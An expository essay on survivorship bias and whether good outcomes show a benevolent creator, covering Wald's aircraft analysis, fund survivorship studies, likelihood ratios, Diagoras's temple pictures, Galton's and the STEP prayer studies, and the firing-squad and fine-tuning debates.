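# Survivorship bias and the inference from good outcomes to a benevolent creator

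## Inferring good intentions from good outcomes

The argument from good outcomes to a benevolent creator belongs to the philosophy of religion. In its simplest form, it holds that things have gone well for us, so whoever or whatever made the world means us well. The good outcome can be as modest as a voyage that ended in harbour or as large as a universe in which anything can live at all. A benevolent creator aims at our good, a malevolent one aims at our harm, and an indifferent one has no concern for our good. The creator need not be a person. The same reasoning fits any optimiser, meaning any process or agent that pushes outcomes toward some goal, and people have applied it to the course of history and to trained AI systems.

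The survivorship objection accepts that outcomes have been good but denies that this shows the creator was benevolent. If the people concerned would have died or never been born had things gone badly, then everyone able to judge the record will find it good, whether or not the creator cared. The Greek sceptic Diagoras raised this objection in antiquity when he pointed out that the pictures of sailors on a temple wall did not include those who had drowned.

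How much the objection weakens the inference depends on the share of witnesses that bad outcomes eliminate, which simple arithmetic can take into account. The mechanism is easiest to see in two cases outside theology.

### Bombers and investment funds

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter as if they were a fair sample of all cases. The standard example is Abraham Wald's work during the Second World War. Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wrote a set of memoranda on how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft by inspecting only those that returned. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

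In Wald's hypothetical mission, 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits in total. The engines make up 27% of the surface area but have only 19% of the hits. Wald assumes that enemy fire strikes each part in proportion to its area, so the missing engine hits must be on the planes that did not return. A naive reader of the figures would conclude instead that engines are seldom hit and don't need protection.

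To make the correction, Wald first estimates the chance that a plane survives a hit anywhere, using the numbers of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In the example, this chance is 0.85. To get the chance of surviving a hit on a particular part, Wald multiplies 0.85 by that part's share of the observed hits and divides by its share of the area. For the engines, this gives 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61, so a single engine hit brings the plane down with probability 0.39. The probability is only 0.05 for a hit on the fuselage, whose share of the observed hits is larger than its share of the area.

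The method needs something from outside the sample, and Wald was explicit about it. Suppose that every hit on the returning planes lies in one area. From those planes alone, an analyst cannot tell whether the guns never reach the rest of the plane or whether hits there are always fatal. Wald proposed to settle the matter from knowledge of how the guns scatter their fire, or from test firings with dummy bullets. (Popular retellings add a scene in which Wald tells the generals to move the armour to the engines. As Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the memoranda contain no advice about armour, though Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis did confirm in 1980 that the military had leaned toward protecting the parts with the most holes.)

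Researchers have measured survivorship bias in finance. Funds that perform badly tend to close or merge into other funds, and many commercial databases list only the funds still in operation. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American equity funds between 1962 and 1995. By the end of the period, 725 of them had disappeared, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Averaging only the survivors overstated annual performance by 0.07% in one-year samples and by about 1% in samples longer than fifteen years. The bias grows with sample length because funds tend to close after several poor years rather than one. In a long sample, a fund's early returns are included only if the fund survived several later rounds of closures.

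Leaving out closed funds does not always make the results look better. Carhart and colleagues found that it also weakens the evidence that performance persists from one period to the next. A fund that does badly two periods in a row is likely to close, so the poor performers that remain in the sample include too many that recovered.

Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by starting from a list of everything that existed at the outset. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every fund in existence at the end of 1976, including those that later merged. The *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes mergers and liquidations among a fund's possible outcomes. Of the American equity funds that ranked in the bottom quarter for the five years to the end of 2020, 23% had merged or liquidated by the end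 of 2025, against 10% of those in the top quarter. Two thirds of the actively managed American large-growth funds that existed two decades ago have since closed, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

### The likelihood ratio and a worked example

Judging how much a filter weakens an inference requires a measure of how strong the inference was without it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. Multiplying a person's starting odds by the ratio gives the odds they should end with. If the ratio is 9, someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end at odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, while someone who started at odds of 1 to 9 should end at even odds. Evidence can have a large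 ratio even if it was improbable on both hypotheses, because the ratio depends only on how the two probabilities compare.

Suppose that a world turns out either well or badly for its inhabitants. A benevolent maker produces a good outcome with probability 0.9, and an indifferent maker does so with probability 0.1. These figures are arbitrary, and the method works the same way with others. If someone survives to observe the outcome either way, a good outcome has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, in favour of benevolence.

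The filter comes in through one more number. A good outcome always leaves a witness, someone able to observe and report it. A bad outcome leaves a witness only with probability s, the chance that failure is seen. Under a benevolent maker, then, a witness exists with probability 0.9 + 0.1s, and under an indifferent maker with probability 0.1 + 0.9s. Among the worlds that have a witness, the ratio favouring benevolence is

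[0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1s)] ÷ [0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9s)].

This is 9 when s is 1, as before, about 5.2 when s is 0.5, and about 1.9 when s is 0.1. It is exactly 1 when s is 0, because every witness then sees a good outcome under either maker.

In an example with s at 0.1, benevolent makers and indifferent makers each create 1,000 worlds. The benevolent makers create 900 good worlds, each with a witness, and 100 bad ones, of which 10 have a witness. The indifferent makers create 100 good worlds, each with a witness, and 900 bad ones, of which 90 have a witness. So 900 of the 910 witnesses under benevolence (99%) report that things went well, compared with 100 of the 190 under indifference (53%). The first share is about 1.9 times the second.

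A good record becomes weaker evidence of benevolence gradually as more failures go unseen. If half of all failures are unseen, the record still favours benevolence by about 5 to 1, so merely pointing out that some failures are missing does not refute the argument. William Roche and Elliott Sober make the general point in *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* (2019) that observation selection effects come in degrees, depending on how much a change in the process of observation alters how well possible observations discriminate between hypotheses.

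People who raise this objection also rarely mention that the filter that weakens the evidence from good outcomes strengthens the evidence from any bad outcome that gets through it. When s is 0.1, only 10 of the 910 witnesses under benevolence see a bad outcome, against 90 of the 190 under indifference. Seeing a bad outcome therefore favors indifference by about 43 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 without the filter.

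### Whether the existence of a witness is evidence

The reasoning so far covers only what a witness would see, given that one exists. But a witness is also more likely to exist under the benevolent maker. When s is 0.1, there are 910 witnesses under that maker and 190 under the alternative. The existence of a witness therefore has its own likelihood ratio, (0.9 + 0.1s) / (0.1 + 0.9s). Multiplying this by the earlier ratio gives 9 for every value of s, because the terms that the filter added to the earlier ratio appear inverted in this one and cancel exactly.

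| Chance that failure is seen (s) | Ratio from the good outcome, given a witness | Ratio from the existence of a witness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

When s = 0, the survivorship objection has no effect on the argument for benevolence if a witness may count the existence of a witness as evidence, and defeats it entirely if not. Much of the philosophical dispute is over whether a witness may do this, and arithmetic cannot settle it.

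Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, uses a fishing example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. An angler nets a large fish from a pond, but the holes in the net are too big to hold small ones. The catch would have been large whatever the pond contained, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch is no evidence that most fish in the pond are large. Many philosophers have concluded that we should take the facts about the process of observation as given before asking how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. If our own existence is one of those facts, a good outcome at s = 0 was certain on either hypothesis and supports neither.

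Kotzen thinks that moral too broad, and changes the story to show why. An assistant now knows what is in the pond and chooses the net to match: large holes if most of the fish are large, small holes if most are small. The assistant hands over a net with large holes and the angler catches a large fish. Taking the net as given, the catch still has a ratio of 1. Yet the angler, who knows about the assistant's plan, has plainly learned that the pond holds mostly large fish. In Eddington's version the choice of net had nothing to do with the pond, and so taking it as given cost nothing. Here the net is itself evidence. Kotzen's rule is to work out how probable the evidence and the process of observation are together:

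P(E and I given H) = P(E given H and I) × P(I given H),

where E is the evidence, I is the information about how someone came by it, and H is the hypothesis. In the worked example, the first factor on the right yields the ratio from the good outcome and the second yields the ratio from the witness. Whenever s is below 1, the maker's character affects the chance that a witness exists, so on this rule the witness counts and the total is 9.

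Kotzen's second objection is that nobody has a principled account of where the process of observation ends. That the net brought up a large fish is also a fact about the process. If we take that fact as given too, the evidence becomes certain on every hypothesis, and then no evidence ever supports anything. Kotzen's own rule avoids this problem because stating the same fact twice on the evidence side of the calculation changes nothing.

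Defenders of the objection can answer that the angler would have noticed if the assistant had handed over the other net, whereas a person who never comes to exist can't notice anything. On this view, people who cite their own existence as evidence are citing the only result they could have observed. Maxwell (2020), in *The Evidence-Observation Distinction in Observation Selection Effects*, sets a stricter condition, requiring that the evidence itself be guaranteed and not merely that nobody could have observed the contrary. Taken at face value, that condition counts against the objection in the worked example, because at s = 0 an indifferent maker still produces bad outcomes nine times in ten, even though nobody can observe them.

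Kotzen's example of the assistant makes it hard to defend a blanket rule that facts about the process of observation never count as evidence. Whether one's own existence counts as evidence is a further question, which philosophers usually debate using the case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad.

### Lost records, absent observers and rival goals

People may reject an inference from a good record for different reasons. One is that the failures are missing from the record. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) gives the example of an investor who estimates how fast companies grow in their first year by sampling firms from the telephone directory. Firms that folded early are unlikely to be listed, so the estimate comes out too high. The investor's own existence didn't depend on which firms survived. The missing firms can in principle be traced, and an investor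 who finds an old register of new companies can correct the estimate. Similarly, an air force can treat the return of 359 planes out of 400 as evidence of how dangerous the mission was, because the people counting were on the ground.

Evidence can also be biased because the failures left no observer. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a filter that arises because evidence can be gathered only where someone exists and is in a position to look. The forum post *Categorizing Selection Effects* calls this filter "anthropic selection" and the loss of cases along the way "attrition". Bostrom regards the effect as no different in principle from fishing with a wide-holed net, but it is much harder to correct. He imagines using telepathy to ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes, so the poll,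 however large, would carry no information about how easily intelligence evolves. Correcting for this would require a record of the planets where intelligence did not evolve, and no such record exists.

Bostrom adds that the poll is uninformative only if intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under either hypothesis. If one hypothesis makes such life so rare that it probably would not have arisen on any planet, then anyone's existence is evidence against that hypothesis. The same is true in the worked example, where an indifferent maker at s = 0 leaves a witness only one time in ten if there is a single world. With a very large number of worlds, either maker is almost certain to leave witnesses somewhere, so their mere existence is no longer evidence for benevolence.

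Where there are no observers, we must infer the value of s from knowledge of which disasters kill everyone and which leave people alive to describe them, rather than from the record. This is especially difficult for the anthropic shadow, the set of past catastrophes that we could not discover because they would have prevented our existence.

The remaining fault can arise even when the record is complete, because goals other than benevolence would have produced the same record. A landlord who cares about the tenants and one who cares only about the building's resale value will both keep the roof sound, so ten years without a leak are almost no evidence of which one owns the building. In the terms of the worked example, s is 1, but the 0.1 may be too low. That figure described a maker with no concern for us whose worlds seldom suit us. If the alternative is instead a maker with some other purpose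 that happens to need us healthy, the chance of a good outcome may also be 0.9, and the ratio then falls to 1 even though we can see every failure.

Only lost records and absent observers are cases of survivorship bias. Rival goals also push the ratio toward 1, which makes them easy to confuse with survivorship bias, but they call for different evidence. The tenants would learn nothing about their landlord by searching for missing failures, and would learn more by seeing what the landlord does in a month when eviction is more profitable than repair.

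A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves people's probabilities unchanged. A believer who has other grounds for putting the probability of a benevolent maker at 80% may keep it there after fully conceding the survivorship objection, and a sceptic at 5% stays at 5%. The objection removes support for benevolence without adding any to its rivals. It even removes a reason to reject malevolence. Suppose that a malevolent maker would produce a good outcome one time in a hundred. Without a survivorship filter, a good record favours benevolence over malevolence by 90 to 1. With s at 0, and given that there is a witness, that ratio is also 1. Anyone who wants to show that the maker is indifferent or hostile needs other evidence, such as suffering that people live to report.

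## Diagoras and the sailors who drowned

The story of Diagoras comes from the third book of *On the Nature of the Gods*, a dialogue that the Roman statesman Cicero wrote in 45 BC. Wynne (2019) explains in *Cicero's Project in On the Nature of the Gods and On Divination* that Cicero thought almost no philosopher denied that the gods exist. For Cicero, the central question was whether they care for us.

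In the second book of Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, the Stoic Balbus argues that the gods care for human beings. He says they made crops, sheep and oxen for human use, and that they look after particular people as well as mankind as a whole. Cotta, a sceptic and a Roman priest, replies with a long list of good men who came to bad ends and bad men who prospered. Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, plundered a temple, had a fair wind home, and joked to his friends that the gods give temple robbers good weather. Cotta grants that good men sometimes do well too, but says we have no good reason to credit the gods for it, and he tells the story of Diagoras to show why.

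Diagoras was visiting Samothrace, an island in the northern Aegean, when a friend showed him pictures that people had dedicated in thanks for surviving storms at sea. The friend asked how anyone could deny providence when prayer had saved so many. Diagoras answered that he could see the people who were saved, and asked where the pictures of the shipwrecked were.

The conversation may never have happened, though the objection is equally good whoever made it. Diagoras, a poet from Melos, lived in the fifth century BC, more than three hundred years before Cicero wrote, and an ancient tradition attributes the retort to Diogenes the Cynic instead. Scholars also disagree about whether Diagoras was an atheist. Whitmarsh (2016), in *Diagoras, Bellerophon and the Siege of Olympus*, describes a consensus of some thirty years that he was not, and that the notorious *Apopurgizontes Logoi* became attached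 to his name only later. Whitmarsh argues that the evidence is consistent with Diagoras having been an atheist and written the work.

### What the pictures leave out

Drowned sailors cannot dedicate pictures, so none of the failed vows appear on the temple wall, and a visitor cannot tell from it how often vows worked. The visitor would see the same 600 pictures if 750 sailors had made vows and 80% had survived, or if 1,200 had made vows and 50% had survived.

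Counting the drowned would give the survival rate among sailors who prayed, but the friend's argument also depends on prayer having raised that rate. If 80% of them survived, prayer helped only if fewer than 80% would have survived without it. Finding out requires a comparison with sailors who faced similar storms and did not pray.

Cicero's next anecdote has a comparison of this kind. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened crew told him that they deserved it for letting him aboard. He pointed to other ships struggling in the same storm and asked whether they were carrying a Diagoras too. Those ships are a comparison group, since they had no atheist on board, and they were doing no better. The comparison is rough, because a god who sent a storm against Diagoras might well catch the neighbouring ships in it. A better test would be whether storms were more frequent on his voyages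 than on other people's. The crew's mistake was not survivorship bias, since all the ships were in plain view.

Francis Bacon retold the story of the pictures in the *Novum Organum* (1620), without naming Diagoras, to illustrate a habit of mind. Once people have settled on a belief, they make everything else support it, and they fail to notice contrary cases, disregard them or explain them away. Bacon saw the same habit in astrology, dreams and omens, where people remember the predictions that came true and overlook the failures, which are more common.

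This is a somewhat different fault from the one at Samothrace. A dreamer who forgets the dreams that didn't come true once had all the evidence, and could correct the error by writing down every dream in the morning. A fair-minded visitor to the temple could still go wrong, because the wall held no record of those who prayed and drowned. Bacon adds that a negative instance has more force than a positive one in establishing a general truth. That holds for the claim that the gods save everyone who prays, which a single drowned worshipper refutes. But the friend claimed only that prayer had saved many people, and testing that requires comparing the survival rates of those who prayed and those who didn't.

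### Great matters and small ones

Balbus says that if a storm ruins someone's corn or vineyard, we should not conclude that the gods hate or neglect that person, because the gods attend to great things and disregard small ones. He does not apply this to the sailors, but he could reply to Diagoras that an ordinary sailor's death is also a small matter, so the drowned are no evidence against providence.

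The Stoic reply undermines the friend's argument, because the rescue of an ordinary sailor is a small matter too. If the gods don't care whether a particular sailor lives, then the survivors lived for some other reason and their pictures are no evidence for providence.

A Stoic could credit the gods with the rescues and still explain the drownings if the gods rescue only sailors whose lives matter to some larger purpose. This position is consistent, but it implies that the survivors were on the whole more important than the drowned, and nobody could check that without a list of both groups.

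Balbus makes a checkable claim when he says that all things turn out well for truly great men. Survivorship bias affects this claim much less, because Romans remembered how their famous men died. Balbus had named Marcellus, a general in the war against Carthage, as one of those whom the gods helped. Cotta asks why, then, Hannibal was able to kill him. He also asks why Marius, whom he calls the most perfidious of men, died comfortably at home in his seventh consulship. A Stoic might answer that Marcellus lost nothing important because virtue is the only real good, but by the same reasoning a sailor who survives a shipwreck gains nothing important.

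Cotta adds that a king who neglects small matters can plead ignorance, but a god cannot. He also points out that the Stoics urge individuals to call on the gods, so the Stoics can hardly say that individuals are beneath the gods' notice.

Cotta also argues that the effect of a gift does not always prove the giver's intention, because people sometimes benefit those they mean to harm. His example is Jason of Pherae, whose attacker's sword opened an abscess that doctors had been unable to cure. Even a full count of the drowned, then, could show that something was saving the sailors who prayed but not why it was saving them.

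### Galton's statistics of prayer

Other people can account for the sailors missing from the pictures. Families know who did not come home, and shipowners and insurers know which vessels they lost. In *Statistical Inquiries into the Efficacy of Prayer* (1872), the English polymath Francis Galton set out to use records of this sort. He mentioned the pictures of averted accidents that Roman Catholics hung in their churches, sometimes by the thousand, but he declined to argue from individual cases because an author can easily pick one-sided examples. He proposed instead to compare large groups that were alike in their physical circumstances but differed in how much they prayed, or how much others prayed for them. The method would work whether God cured a disease directly or guided the doctor's hand, because in both cases the group with more prayer should do better on average.

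Congregations across Europe prayed publicly for the long life of their sovereigns. Galton looked for an effect of these prayers in a table by the physician William Guy, which gave the average age at death of men in various classes between 1758 and 1843. The table, excerpted below, included only men who had lived past thirty.

| Class | Mean age at death | Mean age of eminent members | Number of men |
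|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry | 70.2 | – | 1,632 |
| Clergy | 69.5 | 66.4 | 945 |
| Lawyers | 68.1 | 66.5 | 294 |
| Doctors | 67.3 | 67.1 | 244 |
| Aristocracy | 67.3 | – | 1,179 |
| Royalty | 64.0 | – | 97 |

Royalty had the shortest lives of any affluent class. Galton considered whether royal life might naturally be even more dangerous, with prayer partly making up for it, but he thought this very questionable. The Spectator, replying on 3 August 1872, suggested a family weakness, since the Christian sovereigns of Europe were all descended from one man. If that is right, the 97 royal deaths amount to far fewer than 97 independent pieces of evidence.

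The clergy, whose profession is to pray, outlived lawyers by more than a year and doctors by more than two. Galton attributed this to their quiet life in the country, and noted that the order was reversed among men eminent enough to appear in a biographical dictionary. His explanation may be right, but he appealed to living conditions when the figures favoured prayer and played them down when the figures went against it. The gap between eminent clergymen and eminent lawyers is also only about a month.

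The table leaves out everyone who died before thirty and all deaths by accident or violence, so it can't show whether prayer protects anyone from drowning.

Galton thought missionaries made a better test of prayer than the clergy at home, because a missionary who dies before learning the local language has accomplished almost nothing, so the prayer for a longer life is unselfish. He reported, without figures, that missionaries lived no longer than other people and that many died soon after arriving in the tropics. The Spectator conceded on 7 September that this was a strong point.

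Galton's closest parallel to the Samothrace story was marine insurance. Missionary ships sailed dangerous routes while devout people prayed for them, and traders on the same routes were, by his account, notoriously godless. Insurers set rates by the class of the vessel and its destination, and charged missionaries the same as anyone else. Insurers pay for the ships that sink, so they have every reason to notice if one kind sinks less often. But Galton gave no figures for losses, and equal premiums might only mean that there were too few missionary ships for anyone to detect a difference.

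### The STEP trial

All of Galton's comparisons are weak because the groups differed in more than prayer. A randomised trial addresses this by choosing at random who receives the prayers. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Prayers don't help heart surgery patients* (2006), the largest such trial at the time cost $2.4 million and was funded mostly by the John Templeton Foundation, which has an interest in religion, and a Memphis hospital group.

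In *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) enrolled 1,802 patients awaiting coronary bypass surgery at six American hospitals and randomly divided them into three groups. They told two groups that strangers might or might not pray for them, and strangers prayed for only one of these groups. They told the third group that strangers would definitely pray for them, and strangers did.

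Two Catholic groups and one Protestant group said the prayers for fourteen days, starting the night before each operation. They had only each patient's first name and last initial, and they agreed to ask for "a quick, healthy recovery and no complications". The staff who recorded the outcomes did not know which study group a patient was in.

The researchers also took care not to leave failures out of the count. They telephoned discharged patients to ask about later admissions to other hospitals. They counted a complication for any patient who never had the operation, or who disappeared before the thirty days were up without a known complication. There were 37 such patients, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

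| What patients were told | Prayers from the study's groups | Patients | Any complication within 30 days | Major event | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might receive prayers | Yes | 604 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| Might receive prayers | No | 597 | 51% | 13% | 14 |
| Would receive prayers | Yes | 601 | 59% | 14% | 13 |

The two groups left uncertain about whether they were being prayed for provide the test of prayer itself, and their complication rates were almost identical. Benson and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop of ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.92 to 1.15, which is compatible with a benefit of at most about four percentage points.

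The 59% figure among patients who knew about the prayers was a surprise. Charles Bethea, one of the researchers, wondered whether the news had frightened them into thinking that they were "so sick they had to call in their prayer team". Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation and said the excess might be due to chance. They said chance might also explain why, in the two groups of patients who were unsure whether they were being prayed for, major events such as heart attacks and strokes were more common with prayer than without it.

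Other trials have had better results for prayer. Bob Barth, who directed a prayer research office sponsored by the Association of Unity Churches, told The Christian Science Monitor that about 75% of some 400 studies in the office's collection showed a benefit (*Study highlights difficulty of isolating effect of prayer on patients*). But a collection of studies, like the temple wall, can leave out the failures if researchers are less likely to publish when they find nothing. Trials also vary in quality. *Prayer and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2009) describes a fertility trial in Seoul in which 50% of the women whom strangers prayed for became pregnant, against 26% of the others. The psychologist David Myers recounts in *Arm Twisting With the Almighty* that one of that trial's authors later went to prison for business fraud and another withdrew his name.

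### Believers' objections to the trial

One objection is that about 96% of the patients, in all three groups, expected friends, relatives or fellow worshippers to pray for them anyway. The researchers could not ethically ask anyone to stop, so they were testing whether additional prayers from strangers make a difference. Benson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their results do not challenge the belief that private or family prayer helps.

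Piippo (2015) relays the complaint that the only Protestants involved, a group called Silent Unity, belong to a movement whose leaders have long denied that prayer works miracles. Their prayers may therefore not count as requests to a personal God, but this objection doesn't apply to the prayers of the two Catholic groups.

In *Response to a Statistical Study of the Effect of Petitionary Prayer* (2006), the philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that a loving God could be expected to ignore the prayers in the trial. He imagines a rich man who gives to good causes, partly because he is moved when people take the trouble to write to him. A foundation recruits people to send him letters so that it can measure the effect. When the rich man finds out, he disregards the letters because the writers have no deep concern for the causes. Likewise, the people praying in the trial did not know the patients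 and, in Swinburne's view, were praying to test a hypothesis rather than out of compassion.

If Swinburne is right, we can't learn anything about sincere prayer from the trial. Galton's missionaries are more relevant, since their supporters presumably meant what they prayed, but the groups he compared were poorly matched. It is hard to get both sincere prayers and a fair comparison in one study, because assigning the prayers casts doubt on their sincerity.

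Oren (2024), in *The evidential challenge for petitionary prayer*, compares the evidence for such prayer with that for homeopathy and asks whether believers can justify treating the two differently. The most promising difference, which Swinburne relies on, is that a remedy is supposed to work through a mechanism, whereas an answer to prayer depends on an agent who may have reasons to refuse. Oren also notes that a drowning person with nothing else to try might reasonably pray even while thinking it very unlikely to work.

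Swinburne accepts that most illnesses run a statistically predictable course, apparently regardless of prayer, and he offers reasons why a good God might permit this. But if patients recover equally often with and without prayer, a recovery that follows a prayer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that God answered the prayer. This is a greater problem for the friend at Samothrace, whose only evidence was the pictures, than for Swinburne, who rests his case for God's existence on other grounds.

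## The prisoner who survives a firing squad

The friend at Samothrace forgot the sailors who could not leave pictures. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a good outcome as uninformative whenever nobody could have observed a bad one. The philosopher John Leslie gave the best-known example in *Universes* (1989). A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, because he would have been dead, so the chance that failure is seen (s) is 0. Even so, he should surely suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

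Suppose twelve marksmen fire one shot each, and each misses by accident once in 100 shots. If the accidents are independent, all twelve miss with probability (1/100)^12, or 10^-24. If the marksmen meant to miss, survival is practically certain, so the likelihood ratio in favour of mercy is 10^24. A prisoner who began with odds of one in a million that the squad would show mercy should end with odds of about 10^18 to 1.

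These odds depend heavily on the accidents being independent. If there is one chance in a million that a single cause, such as a batch of bad cartridges, made every shot fail, then a prisoner survives a real execution about one time in a million. Mercy and bad cartridges are then about equally probable. But a spectator would have to allow for bad cartridges too, so this difficulty has nothing to do with survivorship.

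Leslie meant the story as a parallel to fine-tuning, the finding that life would be impossible if certain physical constants were slightly different. Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, gives the example of the early universe's expansion. If it had been very slightly faster, the universe would have become a thinning gas without galaxies, and if it had been very slightly slower, the universe would soon have collapsed. Many people see fine-tuning as evidence of a designer. Others answer that we could not have observed constants unsuitable for life, but Leslie argues that the prisoner could give the same answer and would be wrong.

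### What the prisoner may take as given

Elliott Sober accepted the parallel but at first drew the opposite conclusion. He compared both cases to Eddington's net, which could not hold small fish. Sober argued that, given that the prisoner is alive to observe the result, survival had a probability of 1 whether the execution was real or staged, so it favours neither hypothesis. Likewise, given that we exist, the constants were certain to suit life with or without a designer.

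Nearly everyone thinks the prisoner may infer more than that. Schnall (2009), in *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument*, examines Sober's two explanations of why people think so. One is that we confuse the prisoner with a bystander, who could have seen the prisoner die and so may draw the inference. Schnall finds it bizarre that the force of the evidence should depend on who is reasoning, when the prisoner can make exactly the same argument as a bystander.

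Sober's other explanation is that the prisoner may conclude that survival makes a staged execution more probable than it was before, but not that survival favours a staged execution in the sense of the likelihood ratio. Schnall answers with Bayes' theorem:

P(staged given survival) = P(staged) × P(survival given staged) / P(survival).

If survival has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, the last two terms are both 1, so the prisoner's opinion cannot change.

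Jonathan Weisberg, in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), argues that Sober was wrong about what belongs in the background knowledge. In advance, the prisoner knows only "if I observe the result, I will observe that I survived", not "I will observe that I survived". Anyone who knew the second claim would have no reason to fear the squad. The conditional is true whether the marksmen aim to kill or to miss, so taking it as given leaves the likelihood ratio at 10^24.

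Schnall thinks Sober can avoid this reply. Good inductive reasoning uses everything a person knows, and after the shots the prisoner knows "I am alive", which entails that the marksmen missed. The difficulty is clearer with fine-tuning, because people knew they existed long before anyone measured a physical constant.

Sober later changed his mind about the prisoner but not about the universe. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), he distinguishes the cases by the order of events. The prisoner can take as given that he was alive before the squad fired. Since that did not guarantee he would survive, his survival is evidence that the squad showed mercy. But nobody was alive before the constants took their values, so we can take as given only that we were alive at some later time. The fine-tuning argument assumes that the constants never change, so if they suited life then,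 they were certain to suit it when we measured them. The forum thread *Does probability refute evolution?* reports that in *The Design Argument* (2018) Sober still rejected the fine-tuning argument because of a selection effect.

Schnall doubts that the order of events distinguishes the prisoner's case from ours, because Sober compares the wrong facts. If we must take as given that we were alive after the constants took their values, the corresponding fact is presumably that the prisoner was alive after the volley. That fact guarantees his survival, so the two cases are alike again.

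Schnall answers that a fact can entail the evidence without causing it. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not cause that height. In Eddington's case, the net helps cause the catch to consist of large fish. But the prisoner's survival did not cause the marksmen to miss, and our existence did not cause the constants to suit life. Schnall therefore proposes asking how strongly each hypothesis would have led us to expect the outcome beforehand, given only the facts at that time. The prisoner's survival favours mercy on this test, and Schnall thinks the constants favour design.

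| Position | Taken as given about the prisoner | Does survival favour mercy? | Taken as given about the universe | Does fine-tuning favour design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober at first | Alive after the volley | No | Observers exist | No |
| Weisberg in 2005 | If the prisoner observes the result, it is survival | Yes | If anyone observes the constants, they suit life | Not blocked by a selection effect |
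| Sober later | Alive before the volley | Yes | Observers exist after the constants are fixed | No |
| Schnall | Only the facts before the volley | Yes | Only the facts before the constants are fixed | Yes |

Schnall's test gives the right answer about the prisoner, though apparently by leaving out something he knows. Kotzen's rule gives the same answer without leaving anything out, because it counts "I am alive" as evidence, with a probability of 1 if the squad meant to spare him and 10^-24 otherwise.

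This leaves the difference Sober noticed, that the prisoner existed before the volley but we did not exist before the universe. Bostrom discusses it in connection with a lottery that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen invented. You must draw one straw from 1,048,576 of different lengths, and unless you draw the shortest, you will die before you notice. You find yourself alive, holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks the only reasonable conclusion is that somebody rigged the draw. Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson object that you could have thought about this outcome beforehand, whereas nobody could have thought about the existence of intelligent life before there was any.

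Bostrom changes the story to remove this difference. A mindless machine draws the straw in a universe that is lifeless except for one person, who has lain unconscious since the beginning of time. The machine wakes that person only if it draws the shortest straw. The person who wakes could not consider the odds beforehand, but seems to have much the same reason as van Inwagen's survivor to suspect a rigged draw. However, the sleeper existed before the draw, so the story does not quite match the case of people who would never have existed if the outcome had been different.

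### Many prisoners and many universes

If 10^24 prisoners face squads that shoot to kill, on average one will survive by luck. A survivor may wonder whether this explains their survival.

A large number of executions doesn't by itself make luck the better explanation for a prisoner's survival. Suppose each squad independently has a one-in-a-million chance of meaning to miss. Out of 10^24 prisoners, about 10^18 survive through mercy and one through luck, so a survivor should be as confident of mercy as if there had been only one execution. Luck becomes the better explanation only if mercy is rarer than accidental survival.

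Now suppose that the government stages either every execution or none. If the executions are real, the chance that at least one prisoner survives is about 63%, so "somebody survived" favours staged executions by only about 1.6 to 1. "I survived" favours them by 10^24 to 1, because a real execution almost certainly kills any particular prisoner. A survivor knows the more specific fact and should use it. People usually imagine a creator as responsible for everything or for nothing, just as this government stages every execution or none. The strength of the evidence for a creator therefore depends heavily on whether that evidence is that *some* universe suits life or that *this* one does.

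The same question decides whether fine-tuning is evidence for many universes. Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that some people who explain fine-tuning by many universes commit an "inverse gambler's fallacy". A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. The gambler is wrong because that roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six, however many rolls came before it.

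Leslie and two other philosophers replied that Hacking's story has no selection effect, because the gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was. In Bostrom's version, the gambler has to wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. The probability of getting in is 1/36, or about 3%, with a single roll and about 94% with 100 rolls. Being let in favours 100 rolls over one by about 34 to 1, so inferring many rolls is no longer a fallacy.

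Roger White argued in 2000 that the existence of many universes would not make it more probable that this one permits life. If each universe gets its constants at random, the others have no effect on ours. White accepts that if we knew only that some universe permits life, that would be evidence for many universes. But we know the more specific fact that ours does, which is equally probable however many universes there are.

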